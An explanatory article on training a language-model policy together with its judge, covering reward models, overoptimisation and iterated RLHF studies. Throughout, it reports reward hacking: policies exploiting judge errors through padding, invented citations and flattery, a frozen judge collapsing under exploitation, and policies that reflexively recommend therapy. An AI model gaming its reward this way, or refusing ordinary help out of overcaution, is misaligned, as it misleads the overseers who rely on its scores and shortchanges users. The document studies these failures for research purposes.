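# Training a language model and its judge together

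## What does it mean to update a policy and its judge together?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a scoring procedure assigns the answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes similar answers more likely when the reward is high and less likely when it is low. For arithmetic, the scoring procedure can be a few lines of code that compare the answer with a key. Nobody can write such code to judge whether advice is sensible, so developers use a second language model to produce the reward. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and any language model whose output serves as the policy's reward is called a *judge*.

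In the simplest arrangement, developers train the judge first, freeze its weights, and then train the policy against it. In joint training (also called co-evolution), both change during the same run. The judge trains on answers the policy has just written, and the updated judge then provides the policy's next rewards.

The idea predates chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward predictor trained on the comparisons collected so far. The same loop works for language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips.

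### Once round the loop

Suppose the prompt asks the policy to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The policy samples four answers, and the judge scores each one. An answer sampled during training is a *rollout*, and it is *on-policy* if the current version of the policy generated it. The simplest judge is a *reward model*, a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. A *verifier* decides whether an answer is correct, often after reasoning in text. A *process reward model* scores the steps of an answer as well as its end. Some judges use a *rubric*, a list of written criteria.

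Say the scores are 3, 1, 1 and −1. A common update compares each score with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The four advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy gradient moves the weights along the average of $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, which raises the probability of the best answer and lowers that of the worst. The middle two answers don't contribute to the update. This is the core of GRPO, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) derive in detail in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. If the four scores were equal, all the advantages would be zero and the weights would not change. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage collapse, and it matters here because the policy learns nothing from a judge that no longer separates its answers.

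Many developers also subtract a penalty for drift, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. When the policy and judge are trained together, the reference may be the only one of the three models that is not updated. Penalizing the divergence is optional, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many recipes for reasoning tasks omit the penalty.

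The steps so far would work just as well with a frozen judge. When the judge is trained too, some of the rollouts go to a labeller. For example, a person might read two of the four answers and mark one as better. The share of labelled rollouts can be small; Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. The judge trains on the label, and both the policy and the judge are slightly different for the next prompt.

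Designers have to decide what to do with data from earlier versions of the policy and judge. Christiano and colleagues kept fitting the reward predictor to their accumulated comparisons. *CAFE* (2026), a scheme for search agents, instead rebuilds its set of training pairs from the latest rollouts at every iteration. Stored scores also become outdated when the judge changes. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes how PEBBLE, a 2021 method, keeps old rollouts and rescores them whenever the reward model changes.

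### What a label does to the judge

Most reward models learn from pairs, through the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It takes the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B to be $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss on one labelled pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If a judge gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0, it in effect predicts that people will choose A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chooses A and 1.31 if the labeller chooses B. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus the probability that the judge gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.27 if the labeller chooses A and 0.73 if the labeller chooses B.

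Only the difference between scores enters the loss, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. The policy update isn't affected either, because subtracting the group mean removes the 100. But such shifts make a chart of rewards hard to read across judge updates, because a mean score of 3 from this week's judge and a mean score of 3 from last week's need not indicate equal quality, even by the judge's own standards.

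People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller had answered at random. The predicted probability of any choice then never drops below 5%, which limits the judge's loss on a mistaken label to about 3, however confident the judge was.

Where a label marks a single answer as right or wrong, no pair is necessary. The judge outputs a probability $p$ that the answer is correct, the label $z$ is 1 or 0, and the cross-entropy loss is

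$$L = -z\log p - (1-z)\log(1-p)$$

A process reward model can use the same loss at the end of every step, with a label for each step. (An implicit process reward avoids step labels by reading a token's reward off the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities for that token.)

The choice of loss does not determine where the labels come from. For example, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and train on the pair loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the result is still an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, though no person expressed a preference.

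### How often the judge changes

In the slowest schedule, training goes in *rounds* that last days or weeks. In each round, the policy trains against a frozen judge, then people label a batch of the policy's answers and developers retrain the judge for the next round. Wang and colleagues describe a version from the AI company Anthropic in which developers updated reward models and policies roughly once a week, using fresh feedback on deployed models.

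Alternating blocks are shorter. The policy trains for a stretch, then the judge does, within one continuous run. *CAFE* works this way, although its critic supplies the agent with feedback to act on, where most judges supply a score. The blocks can have a fixed length, or the state of training can end them. Chen and colleagues leave the policy block once a persistent share of rollout groups earns uniformly high scores, and they return to it when progress on the other side flattens out. (What trains on that other side is the writer of the criteria. The model that applies them stays frozen.)

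In the fastest schedule, both models change at every training step. Chen and colleagues cite EvoRubrics, which updates two adapters (small sets of added weights), one for each role. Labels have to arrive within the step, so people are mostly too slow to provide them. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair, and comparing two long essays takes far longer. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by running their system asynchronously, so the reward predictor updated continuously while labels arrived at the pace people could produce them.

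One set of weights can fill the roles of both policy and judge. The agent and critic in *CAFE* share all their parameters, as do the policy and the criteria writer in Chen and colleagues' scheme. An update meant for one role then also changes the other, regardless of the training schedule.

### Who or what supplies the labels

People, the original source of labels, can judge qualities that no program checks, but they are slow and expensive, so developers try to collect more comparisons in each sitting. Wang and colleagues describe labellers who rank between four and nine answers to one prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs of answers. Because these pairs overlap heavily, developers put them all in the same training batch to keep the reward model from overfitting.

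Checkable outcomes, such as whether the final answer matches the key or the program passes its tests, take much less work to label. But the check covers only what it tests, so a wrong argument can pass if it ends in the right number. Labels for each step help catch these errors. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to get them, ranging from people who read every step, through formal proof tools and code execution, to pseudo-labels derived from the final outcome. The survey describes the choice as a trade-off between fidelity and scale.

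A demonstration is an example of the behaviour that the designers want, such as an expert's answer. Christiano and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can extract a reward function from demonstrations if people can demonstrate the task. In a joint loop, the judge can learn to score the expert's answer above the policy's current answer to the same prompt. Each time the policy changes, its new answers can be paired with the expert's existing ones, so the expert has no further work to do. But the label depends only on who wrote each answer, so it is wrong when the policy's answer is better.

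Finally, the models can label their own work. In self-rewarding schemes, a single model generates answers, compares them and trains on its own judgments. A separate language model acting as annotator is a common borderline case. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both as the usual source of preference labels. Strictly, the separate model's labels come from outside the loop, but if it learned from much the same text as the policy, it may well make the same mistakes. How much independence it adds has to be judged case by case.

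An *outside label* is one that neither the policy nor the judge produces. Human comparisons, checked answers and test results all qualify.

### Why the value function in PPO is not a judge

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, resembles joint training because it trains a second network, the value function, alongside the policy. The value function is usually a large language model too, and it learns online from the policy's rollouts.

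The judge defines the reward, and the value function predicts it. At each token, the value function estimates how much reward is still to come. Training fits this estimate by regression to the rewards that recent rollouts received. The algorithm then subtracts the estimate from the observed return, so that the policy learns from the difference. If the judge gives 5 points to a charming falsehood, a perfect value function predicts 5 points.

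A short calculation shows how little a bad forecast can do when it serves only as a baseline. Let $b(s)$ be any quantity that depends on the text so far but not on the next token $a$. Its average contribution to the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}[\,b(s)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A poor baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction. Practical versions of PPO are a little more sensitive to a poor baseline, because they use the value function's predictions to estimate part of the return, and errors in those predictions bias the update. Still, the regression keeps pulling the value function back toward the judge's scores, while only labels can correct the judge's errors.

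*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts the value function with judges that learn offline, from fixed labels, whether an answer is correct. In joint training, the judge's training data also shift with the policy, so the remaining difference is the training target. The judge is trained on labels that record whether an answer was right, while the value function is trained on returns, which record the reward the judge gave it.

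### Four courses a joint run can take

Three curves are enough to tell the outcomes apart. The *proxy reward* is the judge's mean score, which the policy maximises. The *true score* is the quality that the designers want, measured by something outside the training loop, such as separate raters. The *judge's accuracy on fresh rollouts* is the share of the current policy's answers, or pairs of answers, on which the judge agrees with an outside label.

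When the judge is frozen, the familiar problem is *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns proxy reward by exploiting the judge's errors. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true score falls. Updating the judge as well makes other outcomes possible.

| Outcome | Proxy reward | True score | Judge's accuracy on fresh rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
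| Improving together | Rises between judge updates; may dip after one | Rises | Holds or rises |
| Chasing | Climbs on an exploit, drops when retraining closes it, climbs on the next | No lasting gain | Falls, recovers after retraining, falls again |
| Oscillation | Returns to earlier highs and lows | Swings around a level | Swings as old weaknesses reopen |
| Shared errors | Rises or stays high | Stalls or falls | Falls or stays low, and retraining does not restore it |

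Chasing and oscillation can look much alike on a chart. Both can start with a judge that scores long answers too highly, a policy that pads its answers, and a round of retraining that stops the padding. In chasing, the policy then moves to a new exploit each time the judge closes one, such as invented citations and then flattery. In oscillation, the retrained judge scores short answers too highly, so the policy's answers become curt. The next judge learns from those curt answers to favour length, and the padding returns. Saved copies of earlier judges can separate the two, because some earlier judge already gives the current answers low scores in an oscillating run, while the latest exploit in a chasing run is likely to get past the earlier judges as well.

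The judge's measured accuracy can also drop without the judge getting worse. As the policy improves, its four answers may become so similar that any labeller would struggle to rank them. Chen and colleagues use a similar distinction in training. When a group's scores barely differ, they measure how much the answers vary in wording and meaning, and send the group to the criteria writer for repair only if the answers do vary.

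Errors that the policy and the judge share are the hardest to see from inside the run. Suppose the policy writes that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, and the judge scores this highly. If a labeller who knows some optics marks the answer down, the judge learns from the correction. But if the label comes from the judge's own weights, it repeats the mistake, and further training strengthens the mistake in both models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a judge that adapt too closely to one another, without external grounding, can "collapse into shared shortcuts". Accuracy measured against self-made labels would stay high throughout.

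## Why not leave the judge fixed?

Freezing the judge keeps its scores comparable throughout training and saves developers from paying for new labels. The drawback is that the judge has to score different answers from the ones it learned from.

### How optimisation finds the judge's errors

Developers train a judge on answers from some starting model. The policy begins close to that model, so the judge's early scores are about as accurate as its test results suggest. Each update moves the policy toward answers that scored well, and after enough updates the policy writes answers unlike any in the judge's training data. This difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called *distribution shift*.

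Reinforcement learning shifts the policy's answers toward those the judge scores highly, whereas distribution shift in most of machine learning is accidental. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the policy update is the same in both cases. Training therefore selects for the judge's errors as well as the quality the judge can detect.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Let the judge's score be $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true quality and $Z$ is an independent error, both normally distributed. Write $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$ for the variances of the quality and the error. If an answer scores $s$ points above the average score, its quality can be expected to exceed the average quality by

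$$s \cdot \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}$$

If the error varies as much as the quality does, answers that score 2 points above the mean are on average only 1 point better than the mean. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so errors of this kind can't make the true score fall.

The true score can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If the longer answer is always the better one in the judge's training data, the judge learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it well past the point where extra words help. They call this *extremal Goodhart* and the independent-error case *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Retraining on the policy's latest answers mainly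 helps with the extremal kind, because it shows the judge the overlong answers that were missing from its original data.

### From Pong to overoptimisation curves

Christiano and colleagues saw the problem in 2017, when they reran their experiments with all the comparisons gathered at the start of training. On the Atari game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They attribute this to the situations changing during training, so that the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong mostly loses points, so the early clips probably included very few examples of scoring. Labelling mistakes can't explain the result, because a program labelled the comparisons in these runs using the game's true reward.

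Gao and colleagues measured the same effect for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, froze them, and optimised a policy against each one.

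The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is 1.79 at $d = 4.5$, and the whole gain is gone by $d = 12.2$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, so on their reading a larger judge is more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

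More data also helped, but only if it was new. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance.

A KL penalty would take fewer resources than retraining the judge, since it keeps the policy near the kind of answers the judge was trained on. In these experiments the penalty worked like early stopping. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

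They also used the formula to predict what fresh judges would achieve. Suppose developers split the distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and train a new judge before each one. If every round starts a new curve with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each contributes $\frac{d}{k}(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k})$, and the total is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the example above, two rounds over the same distance would add $0.4 \times 4.5 \times \log 2$, or about 1.24, to the peak of 1.79. The term with $\alpha$ doesn't change, so retraining doesn't reduce the independent errors. The prediction can't hold for many rounds, though, because the formula makes the highest attainable gold score proportional to $k$, as if every round could add as much as the first. Gao and colleagues say the formula must break down beyond some number of rounds, and they left the experiment to others.

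These curves are limited in two other ways. The gold model and the judges all came from the GPT-3 family, so a judge's errors may correlate more with the gold model's than with a person's. Gao and colleagues also did not think their policies could manipulate a judge on purpose, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, so removing the judge doesn't remove overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset, which a joint scheme keeps increasing.

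Other recent work tries to keep the judge current. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its judge at the start of every training iteration, before scoring, because a judge trained on early outputs may be miscalibrated on later ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model, so the judge's input changes along with the policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move toward updating the policy and judge together. It cites PRIME as an example, which keeps training its process reward model during the run instead of freezing it after offline training.

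### Cooper, a judge that retrains at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen judge with an updated one on mathematics problems. Both runs started with the same judge, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and outputs the probability that the solution is correct.

The judge's initial training data consisted of solutions by 11 language models to problems from seven datasets. Two checkers marked the solutions: Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, and Qwen3-4B, a language model. Of about 65,000 solutions, Hong and colleagues kept the 58,700 on which the checkers agreed. The finished judge was right on 89.42% of the mathematics items in VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer checkers, compared with 79.93% for Math-Verify.

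Math-Verify rejected correct solutions far more often than it passed incorrect ones. It passed 360 of the benchmark's solutions, and 345 of those were correct, a precision of 96%. But the benchmark contained 549 correct solutions, so the recall was only 63%. Most of the correct solutions it missed were in a format it couldn't parse. A pass is therefore good evidence that a solution is correct, but a fail is much weaker evidence that it is wrong, since 204 of the 738 rejected solutions were correct.

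Cooper relies on the rule mainly for its passes. One training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, the judge scores them, and the policy takes a GRPO update on those scores.
2. Math-Verify checks the same 16 solutions, and Cooper picks one at random from those that pass.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify passes the rewritten version, the assistant tries again.
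4. The judge trains on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the step yields no valid pair for a problem, the judge skips that problem.

The assistant is the model the policy started from, so the corrections don't come from a stronger model. The rule derives the outside label from the reference answer.

The wrong half of each pair is an edited copy of a correct solution, so the policy's own failures never serve as negative examples. If the policy finds a type of wrong solution that the judge overrates, the training pairs will not include a solution of that type with a low mark. The new information is in the correct half, which follows the policy's current style. Because the two halves may differ only slightly apart from the faulty step and the final answer, the judge probably learns to ignore style and attend to the answer. This may be why training also stops exploits that never appear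 in the pairs.

Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems and tested them on five benchmarks. With the frozen judge, accuracy on one of them, MATH500, collapsed around step 120, and the mean training reward jumped to nearly 1. A reward that high isn't credible for a model that had been solving about 58% of MATH500. It also gives the policy poor guidance, because when all 16 scores in a group are close to 1, GRPO's division by their spread magnifies small differences that may have nothing to do with correctness. In the Cooper run, the mean reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

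| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, mean accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 54.57 (printed as 54.93) | 38.50 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Frozen judge | 29.17 (printed as 38.91) | 24.80 |
| Judge updated by Cooper | 58.02 | 42.69 |

Two of the published averages are wrong. The frozen judge's five scores on Qwen are 30.78, 72.04, 29.70, 1.43 and 11.89, which average 29.17, not the printed 38.91. The starting model's average is off by a smaller amount. Hong and colleagues describe the fall as "a 16% relative decrease", but 16 is the difference in percentage points between the two printed averages. The individual scores give a fall of 25 points, or 47% in relative terms, which makes the frozen judge look worse. Their project page repeats the uncorrected figures. They also write that accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58% to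 below 52%, but their table lists 29.70, so accuracy presumably kept falling after the initial drop.

Hong and colleagues also tracked the updated judge on VerifyBench, where its accuracy stayed around 89.7% and varied by less than half a point, so constant retraining evidently did not damage it. But the frozen judge's accuracy on VerifyBench couldn't change, and the policy still exploited it. A fixed benchmark contains other models' solutions, so it can't measure how well a judge grades the current policy's. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, recommends watching for answers that earn unusually high reward but do poorly on independent checks, which would have been more likely to catch the collapse.

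The gain over the rule alone is only 0.54 points on Qwen and 0.50 on Llama. When Hong and colleagues rounded the judge's scores to 0 or 1, the gain on Qwen shrank to 0.38. Gains this small could come from the luck of a single training run. They are also smaller than one might expect from a judge that recognises many correct solutions that the rule rejects. This is probably because a policy trained on the rule learns to write its answers in a form the rule can parse, which would make the rule's low recall matter less. Cooper is therefore strong evidence against freezing this judge, but only weak evidence for using a judge where a rule can already check the answers.

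Updating a judge does not protect it by itself, either. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a judge updated online without balancing its training data soon fell to near-chance accuracy, and the policy trained against it did worse than one trained against the frozen judge.

### A length shortcut and two ways to close it

Mathematics has reference answers, but *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) studies a judge that has only demonstrations. Its method, PARED, trains a classifier called a discriminator to separate expert answers from the policy's. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer came from the expert. The experts were other language models. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers for the main experiments, half for adults and half for children.

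The discriminator's input is eight numbers for each answer, not the text itself: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from a fixed language model, five measures of topic, and the length. It is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, so anyone can inspect what it rewards. Wiliński and colleagues found positive weights on length for both audiences.

Wiliński and colleagues started from a Qwen2.5-3B model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. With the discriminator frozen, the policy's mean answer length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, though the expert answers averaged 532. On held-out prompts, the probability that a random expert answer outscored a random policy answer fell to 0.076, meaning the discriminator rated the policy's answer as more expert-like in more than nine pairs out of ten. When they refitted the discriminator on recent policy answers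 during training, the mean length stayed near 648 tokens and the probability near 0.54, close to the 0.5 of a discriminator that can't distinguish the two.

To measure quality, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained policy with the original Qwen model before fine-tuning. Excluding ties, the policy trained with refitting won 85.8% of these comparisons, and the one trained against the frozen discriminator won 58.1%. The two policies were not compared directly. The fine-tuned model that both started from won 79.0% against the original Qwen model, so training against the frozen discriminator undid much of the gain from fine-tuning, while training with refitting raised the win rate by about 7 points.

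Wiliński and colleagues then repeated the comparison with length removed from the discriminator's inputs.

| Starting model | Length among the inputs? | Win rate, frozen | Win rate, refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original Qwen | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |

When length was left out of the discriminator's inputs, refitting made almost no difference, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. For the original Qwen model, a frozen discriminator without length (83.2%) beat a refitted one with it (72.1%). Most of the benefit of refitting in this study came from suppressing this one shortcut, which the designers could also have removed by hand. Removing a shortcut by hand requires knowing about it in advance. A developer can find it by reading the coefficients when there are eight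 named inputs, but a reward model that reads raw text has no such list of inputs to check.

The win rates also depend on a single language-model judge, which may be biased toward certain styles and lengths. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

### When a frozen model does no harm

Some frozen judges hold up, at least for a while. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge once, on answers from four other models, and then froze it while Qwen3-1.7B trained on its scores. Over 100 steps, the mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. But the run covered only 25,600 answers. By the time Cooper's frozen judge collapsed, the policy training on its scores had written at least 61,000 answers, or more if the stated batch size of 512 counts problems rather than single answers. Good calibration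 may make a judge last longer, or this judge may not have faced enough optimisation to fail. Only a longer run could settle which.

Another approach is to stop using the frozen model's output as the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model can often find the flaw in a solution by comparing it with a reference solution, even if it can't find the flaw unaided. They use one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees the reference solution, and they train the student to match the teacher's comments on the policy's attempts. A second objective rewards the student for correct verdicts.

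They then freeze this verifier and train the policy in a loop with it. The policy writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the policy revises. When the loop ends, the policy gets a reward only if its final answer matches the answer key.

Wu and Raghunathan began with a Qwen3-8B policy that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning on checked answers. Training with feedback raised the accuracy of its first attempts, before any feedback, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on a somewhat easier set. Ordinary training for the same number of extra steps gave no improvement.

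The verifier's errors do little damage here because the policy gets no reward from them. If the policy gets the verifier to accept a wrong solution, the loop ends, the answer fails the check and the reward is zero. The verifier isn't strictly a judge, since its output never serves as reward. Even weak feedback helped. When the policy critiqued its own work, with no reference solutions for the feedback, first-attempt accuracy over both sets reached 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier and 23.7% before this stage of training.

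Using the verifier's own scores as the reward would have been risky. When Wu and Raghunathan had the policy repeatedly revise its solutions using feedback from an untrained verifier, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. No weights changed during those revisions, so a judge's scores can diverge from actual accuracy even without training.

Training can leave the verifier out of the reward only when there is an answer key or some other check that doesn't depend on either model. Essays and advice have no such check, so a judge has to supply the reward and people have to correct the judge.

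## How does RLHF with fresh human labels in every round work?

When people correct the judge in every round, their comparisons accumulate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out this kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a few symbols. After round $t$, the dataset $\mathcal{D}^{(t)}$ holds every pair that people have compared so far, and the next reward model is the one that minimises

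$$\ell(r, \mathcal{D}^{(t)}) - \alpha J^\star(r)$$

and the next policy trains against it. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss over the whole dataset. The second is optional and favours reward models under which some policy could score very well. It makes the judge optimistic about kinds of answers that people haven't compared yet, so the policy tries them and the next labels confirm or correct the optimism. The formula leaves most practical decisions open, such as which versions of the policy write the answers and what people are asked about them.

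### Why Anthropic adopted weekly rounds

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic made weekly updates because they had found that their reward models were least reliable on the best answers.

For reward models trained only on helpfulness, the Bradley–Terry predictions matched people's choices well on ordinary test pairs. But when Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the training data contained few of them. Fresh labels can fix only the shortage of good answers in the training data.

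They also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores until roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other.

The remedy was to have crowdworkers label answers from the best available policy. Training had pushed that policy toward high scores, so its answers supplied the high-scoring examples that the data lacked.

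### One round, from sampling to release

Reinforcement learning narrows a policy's output, so two answers sampled from the newest policy may be nearly the same. Bai and colleagues therefore deployed several snapshots at once, from different stages of training and different rounds. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an openly released family of models, describes pairs of answers drawn from two model variants at varying temperatures (the temperature controls how random the sampling is). Meta included the previous version of the model as a variant, so each round of labelling also compared the old model with the new one.

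*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The second answer in each pair comes either from a pool of policies or from a model that rewrites an answer according to experts' instructions. Nie and colleagues then discard pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, to keep the judge from learning those differences instead of quality.

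The sources of the prompts also differ. Bai's crowdworkers and Meta's Llama 2 annotators wrote their own. Nie and colleagues sample real conversations, filter them for privacy and safety, and remove near-duplicates. They limit each chatbot character to 3% of the sample and require at least 10% of the sample to be opening turns of conversations.

In Anthropic's interface, a crowdworker chatted with the assistant, saw two replies at each turn, and chose one to continue with. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Nie and colleagues also use live chats, along with finished conversations in which the annotator judges only the last reply.

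What the judge can learn depends on how the question to labellers is worded. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest reply, and mostly let them interpret those words. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the *more harmful* of the two. Those labels covered many degrees of bad reply but gave little guidance on what an excellent one would look like. Earlier in the project, many policies had learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attributed to overoptimising for harmlessness. The weekly rounds added no harmfulness comparisons, so the judge's training data on harmful requests came from earlier models.

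Llama 2's annotators also said how much better their choice was, on a four-point scale. Meta turned the answer into a margin $m$ in the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Adding a margin for clear wins raises the loss, so training pushes the two scores further apart. With a score difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with an illustrative margin of 1. Nie and colleagues ask annotators which reply is more engaging. The annotators also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrite a poor reply.

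All three teams keep their old comparisons when they collect new ones. Meta also kept public datasets of other models' answers in the training data for Llama 2's reward model, because they did no measurable harm and might make reward hacking harder.

Bai and colleagues train new reward models in every round. Nie and colleagues start theirs from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier Meta model, and train on the accumulated data. Llama 2's reward models start from checkpoints of the chat model, so that the judge has the same knowledge as the policy. A judge with less knowledge could reward invented facts.

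The policy usually restarts each round as well. Bai and colleagues restarted it from the same initial model each time, according to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), who simulate the main design choices in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Nie and colleagues begin every version from Llama 3.1 70B. Progress therefore carries over between rounds through the data and the judge. An exploit that one policy learns disappears with that policy's weights unless answers that use it become training data for the next policy.

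Up to the fourth version of Llama 2, Meta trained the policy by *rejection sampling*, in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge picks the best, and the policy trains to imitate it. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions. Meta says this solved the problem but gives no figures.

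Before releasing a version, developers need evidence that it is better. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers' choices between models. For Llama 2, Meta compared candidates using its latest reward models, checked the scores against a reward model trained on public data, and had people rate the major versions. Nie and colleagues run a seven-day A/B test that gives randomly chosen users the new model while others keep the old one. They measure *breadth*, the average share of the test's periods in which a user is active, and *depth*, the average engagement among users who are active at all.

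### What the rounds gained

Anthropic first collected 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. It collected another 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness using rejection sampling, usually with the judge choosing the best of 16 answers. It then collected 22,000 more for helpfulness over about five weeks of weekly updates.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the weekly data. But these policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy with a judge that learned from the 44,000 initial helpfulness comparisons, and a second with a judge that learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. Everything else was the same, and crowdworkers preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are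 more useful, but weaker evidence for repeating the loop, since only a third of the second dataset came from the weekly rounds.

The rounds didn't make the judge's scores trustworthy either. Crowdworkers' preferences still didn't match the improvements it predicted, and Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift. The final judge's accuracy was 74% on pairs from the initial model, 70% on pairs from rejection sampling and 67% on pairs from the weekly rounds.

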